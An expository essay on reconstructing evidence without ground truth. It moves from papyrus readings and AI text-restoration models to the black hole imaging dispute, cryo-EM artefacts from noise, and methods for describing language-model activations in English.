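The brackets show that "four" is a restoration, but not how reliable it is. An editor would print the same brackets whether the sum appeared again further down the sheet or "four" was only a guess.

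The dots that editors print under uncertain letters are an imprecise measure of doubt. Youtie (1966), in *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri*, says that papyrologists reading the same papyrus rarely agree on where the dots belong, and that one person's judgement changes from day to day. Many readings printed without dots have also later proved false. Youtie therefore advises scholars to treat an edition as evidence about the papyrus, not as a substitute for it.

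### Guessing the word to read the letter

In a lecture on the papyrologist's daily work, Herbert Youtie, who taught at the University of Michigan, described how such mistakes arise. Youtie (1963), in *The Papyrologist*, argues that copying one letter at a time and working out the meaning afterwards fails on damaged papyri. He quotes the Italian scholar Giorgio Pasquali, who held that nobody can be sure of a letter "unless he has first guessed the word". Some ancient scribes relied on their readers to guess words this way. Tax clerks at Thebes in Egypt reduced predictable words to a squiggle because they were writing for officials who knew what a receipt contained.

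A papyrologist predicts the next word from the text read so far, then looks for it in the ink. If the ink fits, the papyrologist accepts the prediction as a reading, and otherwise tries another. Youtie acknowledges that this process produces false readings as well as true ones, and a faint trace may fit several predictions. Suppose the context makes one word four times as likely as another, and the trace fits both equally well. The odds remain 4 to 1. But a reader who "sees" the likelier word because of the context, then counts the sighting as separate evidence, may feel as confident as if the odds were 16 to 1.

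The Herculaneum ink networks can't use neighbouring words because their window is too small. Human readers need that context, so other people have to check their work.

### How papyrologists correct one another

The most direct check is for someone else to examine the papyrus. Youtie describes a census return, published in 1952, that listed a man, his wife and their household. One son had a different mother, and the editors read his age as 16, which placed him between the wife's own children. This suggested that the man had two wives at once, which would have supported an ancient historian's claim that some Egyptians practised polygamy. In 1954 a second look at the worn numeral showed that the son was 36. He was the eldest by eight years and probably came from an earlier marriage.

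A good photograph can be enough to correct a published reading. In 1929 an editor published a document as a list of religious festivals, with the number of days a priest should be paid for each. In 1951 another scholar studied a photograph of it and found that two of the six "festivals" were ordinary Greek phrases. The document recorded the days a goldsmith's or silversmith's apprentice worked and the days he took off. The new reading also made sense of six opening lines that the first editor had not understood, which is stronger support for it than a new interpretation of the same words would have been.

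Papyrologists also search for parallels, meaning similar wording in other documents. The Duke Databank of Documentary Papyri holds over 65,000 transcriptions (Ast 2022, *Can the Digital Humanities Make Us Better Humanists*). A parallel shows that a phrase was usual, but not that this scribe used it. Corrections go into a running handbook, the *Berichtigungsliste*, which had reached three volumes and 1,100 pages when Youtie spoke in 1962.

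Youtie believed that a true reading, once found, would be visible to every competent papyrologist. This standard is useful because it makes scholars re-examine the ink. In one dispute over whether a papyrus dated from AD 307 or 310, a scholar declared the date illegible and relied on the church historian Eusebius to settle on 307. Youtie objected that the names of the consuls for 307 still had to be visible on the papyrus. But his standard also makes it easy to dismiss a dissenter as incompetent. Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if they all know the accepted reading before they look.

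When the surface that held a word is gone, editors can confirm their restoration only by finding another copy of the text or a *join*, a separate fragment that fits the broken edge and carries the missing letters. Youtie notes that new manuscripts have confirmed many conjectures about literary works. Everyday documents often existed in a single copy, so their editors usually have to wait for a join.

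### The ox in the Tolsum tablet

The Tolsum tablet, a Roman writing board from a mound in Friesland in the northern Netherlands, shows how long an error can last even when the marks survive. Its writer pressed a stylus through a layer of wax that has since disappeared, and only scratches in the wood remain, according to the Fries Museum's *The Tolsum Writing-Tablet*.

In 1917 C. W. Vollgraff published the text as the sale of an ox. He read *bovem*, "ox", in one line and *teste*, "with a witness", in the next. Ninety years later classicists in Oxford studied new photographs of the tablet. The photographers had lit it from several low angles so that shallow scratches cast shadows, and software could make the wood grain less visible. According to eSAD, the Oxford project that produced the images, the classicists wanted a clearer reading of the date. They did not set out to challenge Vollgraff's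 reading of "ox".

De la Flor, Jirotka and colleagues (2010), in *Transforming Scholarly Practice*, filmed the classicists at work. The argument depended on how to read one recurring shape. Vollgraff had read it as E everywhere except in one place on the back, where he read it as A. But scribes of the period normally wrote E as two upright strokes, and the tablet had good examples of that form. If the recurring shape was also an E, the scribe wrote E in two different ways and the text had hardly any As, which is very unlikely in Latin. Reading the shape as A solved both problems.

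Reading one letter as an unusual R then changed *teste* to *res*, "matter", followed by the start of another word. *Bovem* became *quem*, "whom", and *il* became *ad*, "to". These changes support one another because together they suit a legal phrase, which Université Grenoble Alpes' *The «Frisian Ox Sale»* translates as "to whom soever this matter pertains". Bowman, Tomlin and Worp published the new text in 2009. It acknowledges a debt and does not mention an ox.

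The first reading lasted for several reasons. The scratches are barely legible, and *Exit bos frisica, The Tolsum tablet and Roman law* (2009) reports that Vollgraff's version became the standard text for all later editions. Anyone who compared editions would therefore have found agreement that came from one man's reading. The ox also fit a story in Tacitus about a Frisian revolt in AD 28 over a tax on ox hides. Yet part of the evidence against the reading had been in print since 1917, because Vollgraff had read the same shape as two different letters. Better images helped correct the reading, as did checking where the letter A appeared on the tablet.

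The new reading also has difficulties. Its A resembles a form otherwise known from the fourth century, but the text seems to date from the first. The date, AD 29, depends on the name of the consul Fufius Geminus, and one of the classicists said of the supposed F, "I've never seen an 'F' like that before." They also wondered why the tablet named only one of that year's two consuls. *Tolsum revisited* calls the date almost certain, while CODECS's bibliography entry *Worp (Klaas A.)* calls the 2009 transcription tentative. Removing the ox from the text seems much more secure than the individual letters of the date, and later readers can still check both against the scratches on the tablet.

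### How Ithaca and Aeneas fill a gap

A restoration model works on text whose writing surface has been lost. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) introduced one called Ithaca in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* and trained it on tens of thousands of Greek inscriptions. During training, they hid up to half of each passage and adjusted the network to better recover the hidden letters. Ithaca processes single characters as well as whole words, so a half-broken word can still contribute its surviving letters.

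To fill a new gap, a user enters one dash per missing letter. Ithaca calculates a probability for each possible letter at each dash, fills in the single most probable letter across all the dashes, and uses it to help predict the others. It works on many partial answers at once and displays the 20 most probable results. In one test on an Athenian decree with six hidden letters, the first suggestion was the correct συμμαχία, "alliance". Another word common in such decrees, ἐκκλησία, "assembly", was lower on the list.

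Aeneas, its successor for Latin, was trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions. It can also fill gaps of unknown length and retrieve parallels. It finds parallels by converting each inscription into a list of numbers that reflects its wording, date and place, then looking for inscriptions with similar numbers. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) reports that the correct restoration was among the first 20 suggestions 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten characters, and 58% of the time when the length was unknown. The parallels are perhaps the more useful feature, because a historian can read them and judge whether they resemble the damaged text.

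Both teams tested their models by hiding text they already had. In Ithaca's test, with gaps of one to ten characters, the results were:

| Who restored the text | First choice correct | Character errors |
|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| Historians with Ithaca's 20 suggestions | 71.7% | 18.3% |

The "historians" were two graduate students with seven years' training, who could search the training texts for parallels. Assael and colleagues say the students were not yet equivalent to established specialists, and that the test was not a direct contest between people and machine. The test is still good evidence that the list helped these two with short gaps, since they did better with it than they or Ithaca did alone.

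Google DeepMind tested Aeneas with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions. Historians did best when they had both the parallel inscriptions and the model's predictions. But they worked on the texts first without Aeneas and then with it, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the texts a second time.

### Longer gaps and unknown lengths

Papyri are harder to restore than inscriptions. Many inscriptions have evenly spaced letters, so an editor can count how many are missing, but a scribe writing quickly on papyrus might squeeze ten letters into the space of four. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 600 million words of Greek to fill gaps without being told their length. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because most of the gaps were very short, and editors can fill those unaided.

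That is only partly fair to Ithaca, whose developers gave equal weight to every length from one to ten characters. But they stopped at ten, and length matters a great deal. The table shows how often Apollo Restore's first 20 suggestions included the right answer (in the last column, the editor's answer) when the model was given the gap's length.

| Texts | Hidden text, 1–10 characters | Hidden text, 1–20 characters | Real gaps, agreement with the editor |
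|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday papyri | 80.6% | 63.2% | 85.9% |
| Literary papyri | 54.6% | 32.7% | 73.7% |
| Inscriptions | 61.0% | 39.3% | 74.7% |

On everyday papyri, the first suggestion was right for 43.2% of hidden gaps of up to 20 characters when the model was given the gap's exact length, and 33.2% when it wasn't. An older papyrus model scored 15.5% even with the length.

In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026) found a steeper drop in medieval Latin. They used 1,184 legal documents from Bologna that had never been public, so no existing model could have memorised them. After further training on part of the collection, Aeneas restored 72% of hidden gaps of up to seven characters at the first attempt, but only 29% of longer ones. When it was not given the length of the gap, the figures were 42% and 6%.

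### Are lost words like hidden ones?

Researchers can test a model by hiding surviving words and measuring how often it recovers them, but historians want to know how often it recovers words that are actually lost. The two rates could reasonably be expected to be similar, because a stone breaks regardless of what is written on it. If damage is random, the lost words should be about as predictable as the surviving ones.

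Damage often removes the surrounding context along with the missing words. Youtie describes papyri that have lost their whole left or right half, or have cracked along old folds, so that every line has a hole. Zhang and colleagues matched the lengths of their artificial gaps to those of real ones, but they left out the shortest and longest lengths and placed the gaps at random in intact stretches of text. A model restoring a papyrus that has lost half its width would have much less context to use than it had in these tests.

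The gaps that still need filling are also a biased sample, because editors fill the easy ones first. In the Bologna documents, the gaps experts had restored had a median length of 6 characters, compared with 9 for the open gaps whose length they could estimate. The content probably differs too. Aeneas correctly restored 68% of hidden gaps in the documents' standard openings but 41% in the notaries' summary notes, which are full of particular names and properties. Its overall accuracy would be about 66% if nine gaps in ten were in openings, but 44% if nine in ten were in notes.

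In the Apollo Restore results, the model matched editors' restorations of real gaps more often than it recovered hidden text whose wording was certain. Lost words are unlikely to be easier to recover than surviving ones. The likely explanation is that editors had restored only the gaps where the context left little choice, and that both they and the model chose the usual phrase.

Another test by McGovern and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar inscriptions are harder for Ithaca to restore. Ithaca's 20 suggestions included the right answer for 78.3% of hidden gaps in its developers' test, but for 43.0% in McGovern and colleagues' test, which excluded every inscription that shared a run of 25 letters with Ithaca's source collection. This stops memorisation from inflating the score, but it also removes many texts with standard formulas, which a newly found inscription might well contain. The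 true figure for an ordinary new find may lie between the two.

Even good average performance is little evidence that a model has correctly restored the unusual word that would change a historian's mind. Evaluators noticed that Apollo Restore, trained on papyri as well as inscriptions, sometimes suggested words more typical of papyri. In one inscription it treated a word as meaning bedding, whereas the evaluators understood it as street paving.

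### Restorations learned from restorations

Assael and colleagues kept earlier editors' restorations, marked by square brackets, in Ithaca's training texts so the model would have more text to learn from. Suppose an editor restored a formula in one inscription a century ago, and others copied it into their restorations of 40 more. A model trained on all 41 would probably suggest the same formula for the next similar gap, and a historian might take the suggestion as independent support for the original guess.

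Ithaca's developers say that circularity would be a problem only if the model were presented as finding the one true answer, whereas it offers plausible suggestions for a scholar to judge. They argue that earlier restorations are also plausible suggestions by experts, so the model should learn to produce suggestions like them. They also deny writing "history from square brackets", the mistake of treating a restoration as an established fact.

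This is a good defence of Ithaca as a source of ideas, but a weaker defence of its accuracy scores, which assume one true answer. The developers say that they hid undamaged text, but if their software removed the brackets that mark editors' restorations before choosing what to hide, some of the "correct" answers were editors' guesses. In a separate demonstration on an inscription with 378 missing letters, they used a respected modern edition as the ground truth and counted Ithaca's 45 disagreements with it as mistakes, although nobody knows how many of them really were mistakes.

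However, a model trained on old scholarship can produce results that differ from it. In a test of dating rather than restoration, the developers removed a group of Athenian decrees with disputed dates from the training data, then used Ithaca to date them. Its dates were on average 5 years from those that recent scholars prefer, compared with 27 years for the traditional dates in the database.

McGovern and colleagues say that Apollo Restore was never trained on scholarly restorations, but also that they filled existing restorations into the texts before hiding new passages. This may have kept the restorations out of the answers, but the model would still have learned from them as context. Zhang and colleagues refused to use restorations as test answers because nobody can guarantee that they match the lost original. This seems the right rule for any test that reports accuracy.

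If a scholar prints a machine's suggestion in ordinary square brackets, there is also a risk that future models will learn from it as if it were an expert's own work, much as an ink network can learn from its own pseudo-labels. McGovern and colleagues recommend labelling machine-proposed restorations. Square brackets don't show whether a person or a machine proposed the words inside them, so an editor would have to add the label in the notes.

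### Choosing from a list

In a blind comparison, 20 specialists judged Apollo Restore's suggestions against published restorations of real gaps. McGovern and colleagues report that on everyday papyri the model was at least as good as the editor in 77% of cases, but in 63% of cases its first suggestion was the same as the editor's. Where the two differed, specialists preferred the editor 55% of the time and the model 16%, and called them equal in 21%. The researchers acknowledge that the specialists were judging plausibility, not truth. For example, "five drachmas" is as plausible as "four drachmas", but at most one of them can be the correct restoration of a given gap.

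A list of suggestions can remind people of something they missed. Six specialists worked on a tax receipt signed by a man called Germanos, whose name was missing from the opening. Both specialists using Apollo Restore supplied the name, but only one of the four working without the tool did. The researchers also think that a shortlist makes scholars more confident that a gap can be filled at all. That confidence is welcome if the right answer is on the list, but for the longer gaps in the Bologna documents, Aeneas's first ten suggestions included it only 35% of the time, even when the length of the gap was known. A scholar who always chose from those ten would be wrong in at least 65% of cases, however good their judgement.

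The developers reply that several ranked suggestions are better than one. Yannis Assael told Science News, in *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, that Aeneas offers a new way of "modeling historical uncertainty". A list of 20 would have been better for the Tolsum tablet than 90 years of one standard text. But all 20 come from the same model and may share its blind spots. The published averages also don't show how often historians abandoned a correct restoration after seeing the list. Researchers could count this if historians wrote down their own restorations before seeing it, as they did in the Aeneas study.

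A phrase in PHerc. 1667, the Herculaneum scroll described earlier, shows how much a model's list of suggestions can depend on one letter. The editors could read πο at the start of a damaged stretch and ως at the end, but were unsure of the letters between. They suggested either πονηρῶς, which would make people "by nature base", or ποιεῖν ὡς ("to do as"), which would describe what it is in our nature to do. Apollo Restore's first choice was ποικίλως, which would make people "by nature diverse". When McGovern and colleagues changed τὰ to τὸ a few words earlier, an alternative from the editors' notes, the model's first choice became ποιεῖν ὡς. They then examined the published images and concluded that the ink strongly supported this version. Other papyrologists can examine the same ink and disagree, but if that piece of papyrus had been missing, they could have compared only the grammar.

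## Black hole images and protein images

Papyrologists can often check a reading against the ink, but astronomers cannot get a closer view of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. Biologists cannot see the atoms of a single protein molecule either, because an electron beam strong enough to show them would destroy it. As controls, researchers in both fields therefore ran their methods on data from a different object, or from no object at all, to see whether the same image would appear.

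### Ten pairs of telescopes

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a worldwide network of radio telescopes. In April 2017, seven of its telescopes, at five sites in Chile, Hawaii, Arizona, Mexico and Spain, observed M87 on four days. Theory predicted a bright ring around a dark centre. The ring's size would depend on the black hole's mass, and two estimates of that mass differed by a factor of about 1.7.

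Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly the sky's brightness matches one pattern of stripes, much as each reading in an MRI scan does. Telescopes that are farther apart measure finer stripes. As the Earth turns, each pair's separation as seen from M87 changes, so one pair measures a series of patterns. But five sites form only ten pairs, which leave most patterns unmeasured, so many different images fit the readings.

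Each reading has a strength and a *phase*, an angle that gives the position of the stripes. Air above a telescope delays its signal and shifts the phase for every pair that includes it. Astronomers can cancel these shifts by adding the phases around a triangle of telescopes. Suppose the true phases for the pairs AB, BC and CA are 20°, 30° and 40°, which add up to 90°. If the air above B causes a shift of 100°, the readings become −80°, 130° and 40°, which still add up to 90°. This sum, called the *closure phase*, is robust to these shifts, but using it loses some information because five sites give ten phases and only six independent closure phases.

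Astronomers recover part of it by *self-calibration*. They assume that a trial image is correct, calculate what telescope errors would explain the mismatch between it and the readings, correct the readings and make a new image. After several rounds, the image and the corrected readings agree. But a false trial image can produce corrections that support it, much as an ink network's mistakes can become pseudo-labels for further training.

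### Four teams in isolation

*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) warns of "collective confirmation bias", a particular danger because nobody had made a comparable image of a black hole before. The collaboration therefore split its imaging experts into four teams. For seven weeks the teams could not discuss their images with each other, or even which data seemed unreliable. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, a traditional method that builds an image from points of light. The other two used newer methods that, like the older MRI methods, search for an image that fits the data and satisfies a prior, such as smoothness.

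All four images showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly the width of an orange on the Moon seen from Earth, and brighter in the south. The teams' images differed considerably in the ring's thickness and in how its brightness varied around the circle.

Isolation prevented the teams from copying one another or settling on a compromise, but they all still had the same readings, with the same gaps, and knew that theory predicted a ring.

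### Shapes without a ring

The collaboration next tested its software on simulated objects, which served the same purpose as phantoms in CT. The objects were a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of blobs. The researchers sized them so that signal strength would rise and fall with telescope separation roughly as it did for M87, which made the shapes fairly hard to tell apart. They then simulated the readings that the 2017 telescopes would have recorded, including telescope errors.

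The researchers processed these data with three software packages, using 49,308 combinations of settings in total. They kept the 2,131 combinations that fitted the real M87 data adequately and recovered the simulated shapes well enough. They made the main images of M87 with the settings for each package that had done best on the simulated shapes.

This could have favoured settings that just reproduced the test shapes. To check, the researchers left out one shape at a time and chose the settings again. With settings chosen using only the ring, the crescent and the pair of blobs, all three packages still recovered the disk as a disk. This is better evidence than another ring image would have been, because it shows that the software could produce something other than a ring from equally sparse data.

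The test was imperfect because none of the simulated objects reproduced every feature of the M87 readings. The researchers had also used the structure found by the four teams to decide where one package, DIFMAP, could place light, so its ring was not entirely independent of the earlier ones.

### Which features survived

The table gives the range of each package's measurements over the four days. The last column compares the brightness at the centre with the average brightness around the ring.

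| Software | Diameter (microarcseconds) | Ring width (microarcseconds) | Relative brightness of centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | 37.2–40.7 | 27.5–29.0 | 0.4–0.5 |
| eht-imaging | 39.3–41.0 | 15.5–16.2 | 0.04–0.08 |
| SMILI | 40.5–42.3 | 15.6–16.1 | 0.000004–0.0002 |

The ring's diameter hardly depended on the software, and its southern side was always brighter. The ring's width and the darkness of its centre depended heavily on the method, partly because the researchers blurred the DIFMAP images, as is usual with CLEAN. The collaboration reported only upper limits for these two quantities. It also warned against trusting three bright "knots" on the ring, since it could neither confirm nor reject them.

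The ring also survived without the Hawaiian telescopes and without the Mexican one, though leaving out the Mexican telescope moved the ring's bright side to the opposite side. Without the telescopes in Chile or the one in Spain, the software reconstructed the ring poorly. An image made only from closure phases and similar error-cancelling combinations of signal strengths still had the right diameter and was brighter in the south, so self-calibration alone had not created those features.

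The researchers also compared the telescope errors inferred from the M87 image with those from 3C 279, a much brighter object that they had observed in alternation with M87. The two sets followed broadly similar trends, as they should if the errors came from the telescopes. The Mexican telescope had some large errors only on M87, which the researchers attributed to difficulty pointing at a fainter source. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the errors.

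### A core and a knot

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reanalysed the public data and found no ring. Their image shows a bright core, a knot about 33 microarcseconds away, another feature farther out and a long jet like the one astronomers see at longer wavelengths. They argue the three packages agreed because they shared two flaws.

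One alleged flaw was the pattern of gaps. In an unprocessed image from these telescopes, a single point of light would have false copies about 45 microarcseconds away, each more than 70% as bright as the real one. That distance is close to the diameter of the reported ring. The other alleged flaw was a narrow field of view, which forced the software to fit all the light into a small area. When Miyoshi and colleagues removed this restriction from the DIFMAP procedure, the image showed a core and knot instead of a ring.

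They also simulated noise-free data from a single point, then self-calibrated the data using the EHT ring as the trial image, and got a ring. This demonstrates the danger of self-calibration well, but they supplied the ring themselves, whereas the eht-imaging and SMILI procedures started from a round blob. Self-calibration also cannot change closure phases. These are zero for a single point and often were not for M87, so a false ring made this way should fit the closure phases badly.

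The simulated shapes are the best evidence against the argument about gaps. If the gaps and the field of view turned any object into a ring, the disk and the pair of blobs should have become rings too. Miyoshi and colleagues object that DIFMAP did not reproduce the simulated shapes correctly, and that the collaboration chose settings that recovered the right image without checking whether they also recovered the simulated errors. The objection is somewhat convincing for DIFMAP, which produced the least accurate test images for all four shapes. It is less so for the other two packages, which Miyoshi and colleagues did not examine because they considered them new and difficult to study.

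Comparing the images with the data did not settle the dispute. Miyoshi and colleagues found no significant difference in how well their image and the DIFMAP ring matched the closure phases. The typical mismatch was 40.5° for their image and 38.5° for the ring on the first two days, and 43.2° and 43.7° on the last two. Their image matched the signal strengths better, but only after they had used each image to calibrate the data, so they acknowledge that this comparison measures internal consistency. Their image also contains a bright spot that they consider false.

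### Other analyses and new readings

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration replied in June 2022, in *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*, that the new analysis misunderstood the data and methods, and that the ring appeared with many settings, including different fields of view. It added that the 2017 data could not determine the large-scale jet. This fits its simulations, in which every object had a jet and no package recovered it. The collaboration had predicted this omission, so the jet's absence from the image is little evidence against the ring. Miyoshi and colleagues published a rejoinder, *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"*, in August 2022.

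The collaboration's reply listed four independent analyses that had found a ring, but they are not equally strong evidence. Patel and colleagues tried to reproduce the original image, while Lockhart and Gralla asked how narrow the ring was, which assumes that there is a ring. The most relevant analysis is by Carilli and Thyagarajan, who used *hybrid mapping*, the same general technique as Miyoshi's group. Thyagarajan (2021) describes it as repeated self-calibration and imaging with a model assumed beforehand. The two groups used a similar technique on the same public data and obtained different structures, which suggests that the choices made in applying the technique strongly affect the result.

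All four analyses used the 2017 readings, so they could not rule out a problem with the gaps in them, but new observations could. In *The persistent shadow of the supermassive black hole of M 87*, Akiyama, Alberdi and colleagues (2024) applied five imaging methods to data from April 2018, when a telescope in Greenland had joined the network, and again found a ring. Akiyama, Albentosa-Ruíz and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon-scale variability of M87*, extend the comparison to 2021. Persistence alone would be weak evidence, because an artefact caused by the telescopes' positions would also persist, but the additional telescope makes it stronger. Lu and colleagues' 2023 image is also valuable because it came from a largely different network observing at a longer wavelength, and it shows a ring together with the jet.

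Miyoshi's group has not accepted this. Its follow-up, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), attributes the other independent ring results to the same cause and compares the group's image with the longer-wavelength one. *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A* (2024) makes the same argument about the EHT's image of the black hole in our own galaxy. The collaboration rejected that argument too, according to heise online's *Allegedly faulty image of Sagittarius A*. The ring in M87 is still very probably real. The main evidence is that the software recovered other shapes when it should have and that the ring reappeared in new readings.

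### Einstein from noise

Cryo-electron microscopy produces many images, but each is mostly noise. Researchers freeze many copies of a protein in a thin layer of ice, each at an unknown angle, and photograph them with a weak electron beam. Software shifts and turns every image until it best matches a reference, then combines thousands of them so that the noise averages away.

An average of pure noise images should be flat grey, but aligning the images to a reference picture first can make that picture appear in the average. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reprints a demonstration by Shatsky and colleagues, in which 1,000 images of pure noise, aligned to a photograph of Albert Einstein, produced a recognisable Einstein. Richard Henderson, a pioneer of cryo-EM, used the example in a 2013 warning to the field.

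A row of four pixels is enough to show how it works. Let the reference be (1, 0, 0, 0), with one bright pixel at the left. Suppose one noise image is (0.2, −0.5, 1.3, −0.9). The best match comes from sliding the row until its largest value is at the left, with pixels that fall off one end returning at the other. This gives (1.3, −0.9, 0.2, −0.5). The software does the same to every image, so the left pixel always receives the largest of four random numbers. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average approaches

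(1.03, −0.34, −0.34, −0.34).

The bright pixel has returned, although no image contained it. Without alignment, all four values would approach zero.

Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analyse the general case. They write the final image as

x̂ = (1/M) Σ T₋ᵣ nᵢ,

where M is the number of images, nᵢ is the i-th noise image, r is the shift at which the reference best matches that image, and T₋ᵣ moves the image back by that amount. They prove that the phases of the stripes in x̂ approach those in the reference. Phases largely determine where edges and contours appear, which is why the result looks like Einstein even if its contrast is wrong. The average squared error in the phases falls in proportion to 1/M, so doubling the number of noise images halves it. More data would normally help to correct a mistake, but here they make the false portrait clearer.

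Their proof covers simple shifts. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to rotations and to flat projections of a solid object, which are closer to real microscopy. According to the paper, the size of the effect in a full analysis is hard to calculate because the steps interact. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) studies what happens when software repeats the alignment, using each result as the next reference.

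### The HIV envelope protein

Mao, Castillo-Menendez and colleagues (2013), in *Molecular architecture of the uncleaved HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer*, described the protein that HIV uses to enter cells, which is a target for vaccines. They claimed a resolution of about 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres). Henderson and other critics replied that the images might contain no protein, in which case the structure would have been produced from noise, like the Einstein image. Mao and colleagues defended the structure. Balanov and colleagues count four follow-up papers in the same journal.

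Once the images were public, other researchers could test them. *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (Heymann, 2015) proposed aligning the disputed images to the finished structure, doing the same with an equal number of pure noise images, and comparing the results. If the disputed images contain the protein, they should produce the more detailed structure. Real images did so in two undisputed cases, a large protein from a sea snail and the shell of a virus.

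The set from the HIV study contained 124,478 images. They did better than artificial noise only in samples of fewer than 100, and Heymann suggests this was because the noise had a different mix of coarse and fine detail. Both the images and the noise appeared to support the claimed resolution of about 6 ångströms.

He then aligned the HIV images using only details coarser than 20 ångströms. Any finer information about the protein in the images should still have appeared in the average, but the average reached a resolution of only 18 ångströms. This is strong evidence that the images could not support the published structure, though it does not show that every feature of the structure was wrong. Researchers have since obtained detailed structures from stabilised forms of the protein, according to the review *Cryo-electron microscopy in the study of virus entry and infection*, so biologists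 no longer depend on those images.

### Comparing two halves of the data

Biologists' usual safeguard, which they call the "gold standard", is to split the images into two halves and process each separately. Software then compares the two resulting structures at each level of detail, much as the FDA researchers' test compares patches of a CT image. The structures should agree on details that come from the protein and differ on those that come from noise, because the two halves have unrelated noise.

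This works only if the two halves do not get the same details from a shared source. Suppose a researcher splits the four-pixel noise images into two halves and aligns both to (1, 0, 0, 0). Each half gives roughly (1.03, −0.34, −0.34, −0.34), so the two agree almost perfectly. In the same way, Heymann's noise images could appear to reach 6 ångströms because he had deliberately aligned them all to the same detailed structure. The proper procedure starts both halves from a very blurred reference, which cannot supply fine detail to either.

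A shared template can also affect both halves before the data are split. Software first has to find the protein copies in large, noisy photographs, and it often looks for patches that resemble a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that this step alone can produce structure from photographs of pure noise. Both halves then contain patches chosen for their resemblance to the same template, however carefully the researcher keeps the halves apart afterwards.

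*High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) describes a check on the later steps. A researcher replaces the fine detail in the images with noise and repeats the processing. Any fine detail that still matches between the halves must come from the processing. Chen and colleagues report that researchers had been reluctant to use the two main safeguards against this problem because the safeguards gave lower estimates of resolution.

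Another check is to photograph the same frozen copies twice, tilting the sample by a known angle in between. The angles the software calculates for each copy should differ by that amount. This check is harder to pass by accident because the known tilt comes from the microscope, not from the reference.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between methods is informative only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a method draws a ring 95% of the time when the object is a ring and 90% of the time when it is a disk. A ring from this method multiplies the odds that the object is a ring by only 1.06, and rings from three such methods with independent errors multiply them by about 1.2. If each method drew a ring from only 5% of disks, three rings would multiply the odds by 6,859. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by testing the methods on other shapes.

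The methods' errors must also have different sources. Suppose three checkers each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of cases, or 0.1%. If all their errors come from one shared flaw, they are all wrong together in 10% of cases, and the second and third checkers add nothing to the first.

Most real checkers share some of their errors but not all. Suppose a shared flaw misleads all three checkers in 2% of cases, and the rest of each checker's 10% error rate is independent. All three are then wrong in about 2.05% of cases, roughly 20 times the rate for fully independent errors. Using ten checkers lowers this only to 2%, because each new checker has the same flaw.

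By this reasoning, astronomers would have learned little from a fourth software package about whether the gaps in the 2017 readings had created the ring, but they could learn a good deal from one more telescope in Greenland. The Herculaneum ink networks had the same limitation until the team scanned the scroll again.

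## Descriptions of an AI model's internal state

A language model splits text into short pieces, called *tokens*, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, its *activation*. A researcher with access to the model can record every activation exactly. But nobody has an independent record of what the numbers mean, such as whether they encode a suspicion that the prompt is a test. An English description of an activation is therefore a reconstruction without ground truth.

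### Training one model to describe another

The simplest method, Patchscopes, inserts the activation into an ordinary language model's prompt and has the model complete a sentence about it. LatentQA, introduced in 2024, trains the describing model first. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. For example, researchers instruct the target model to talk like a pirate, record its activations, and train the describing model to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the answer because it follows from the instruction.

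Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on a more varied set of about a million examples. Some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the recorded activations. These *activation oracles* accept any question, but they often guess wrongly and were not trained to express doubt.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a system that needs no question. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts. The *verbalizer* turns an activation h into a short text, and the *reconstructor* uses only that text to calculate a rebuilt activation ĥ. Training adjusts both parts to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

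FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the NLA's error is 30, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is a kind of data consistency check, but physicists know an MRI scanner's forward model independently, whereas the reconstructor is trained alongside the verbalizer. The two could develop a code that rebuilds activations well but means nothing to a reader. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude guessed what a model would be processing at the end of a text, then penalised the verbalizer for departing from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the FVE, so the exact wording probably doesn't hide a code.

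### Three possible sources for one sentence

Suppose the target model processes "Her flight lands in Paris at noon" and the describer returns "this is about France". The activation may encode France, or it may encode only "Paris", and the describer may have added the country from its own training. The describer may also have recovered the whole sentence from the activation and inferred France from the text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. The description is equally fluent in all three cases, but the first is the only one in which it shows that the target model had connected Paris with France.

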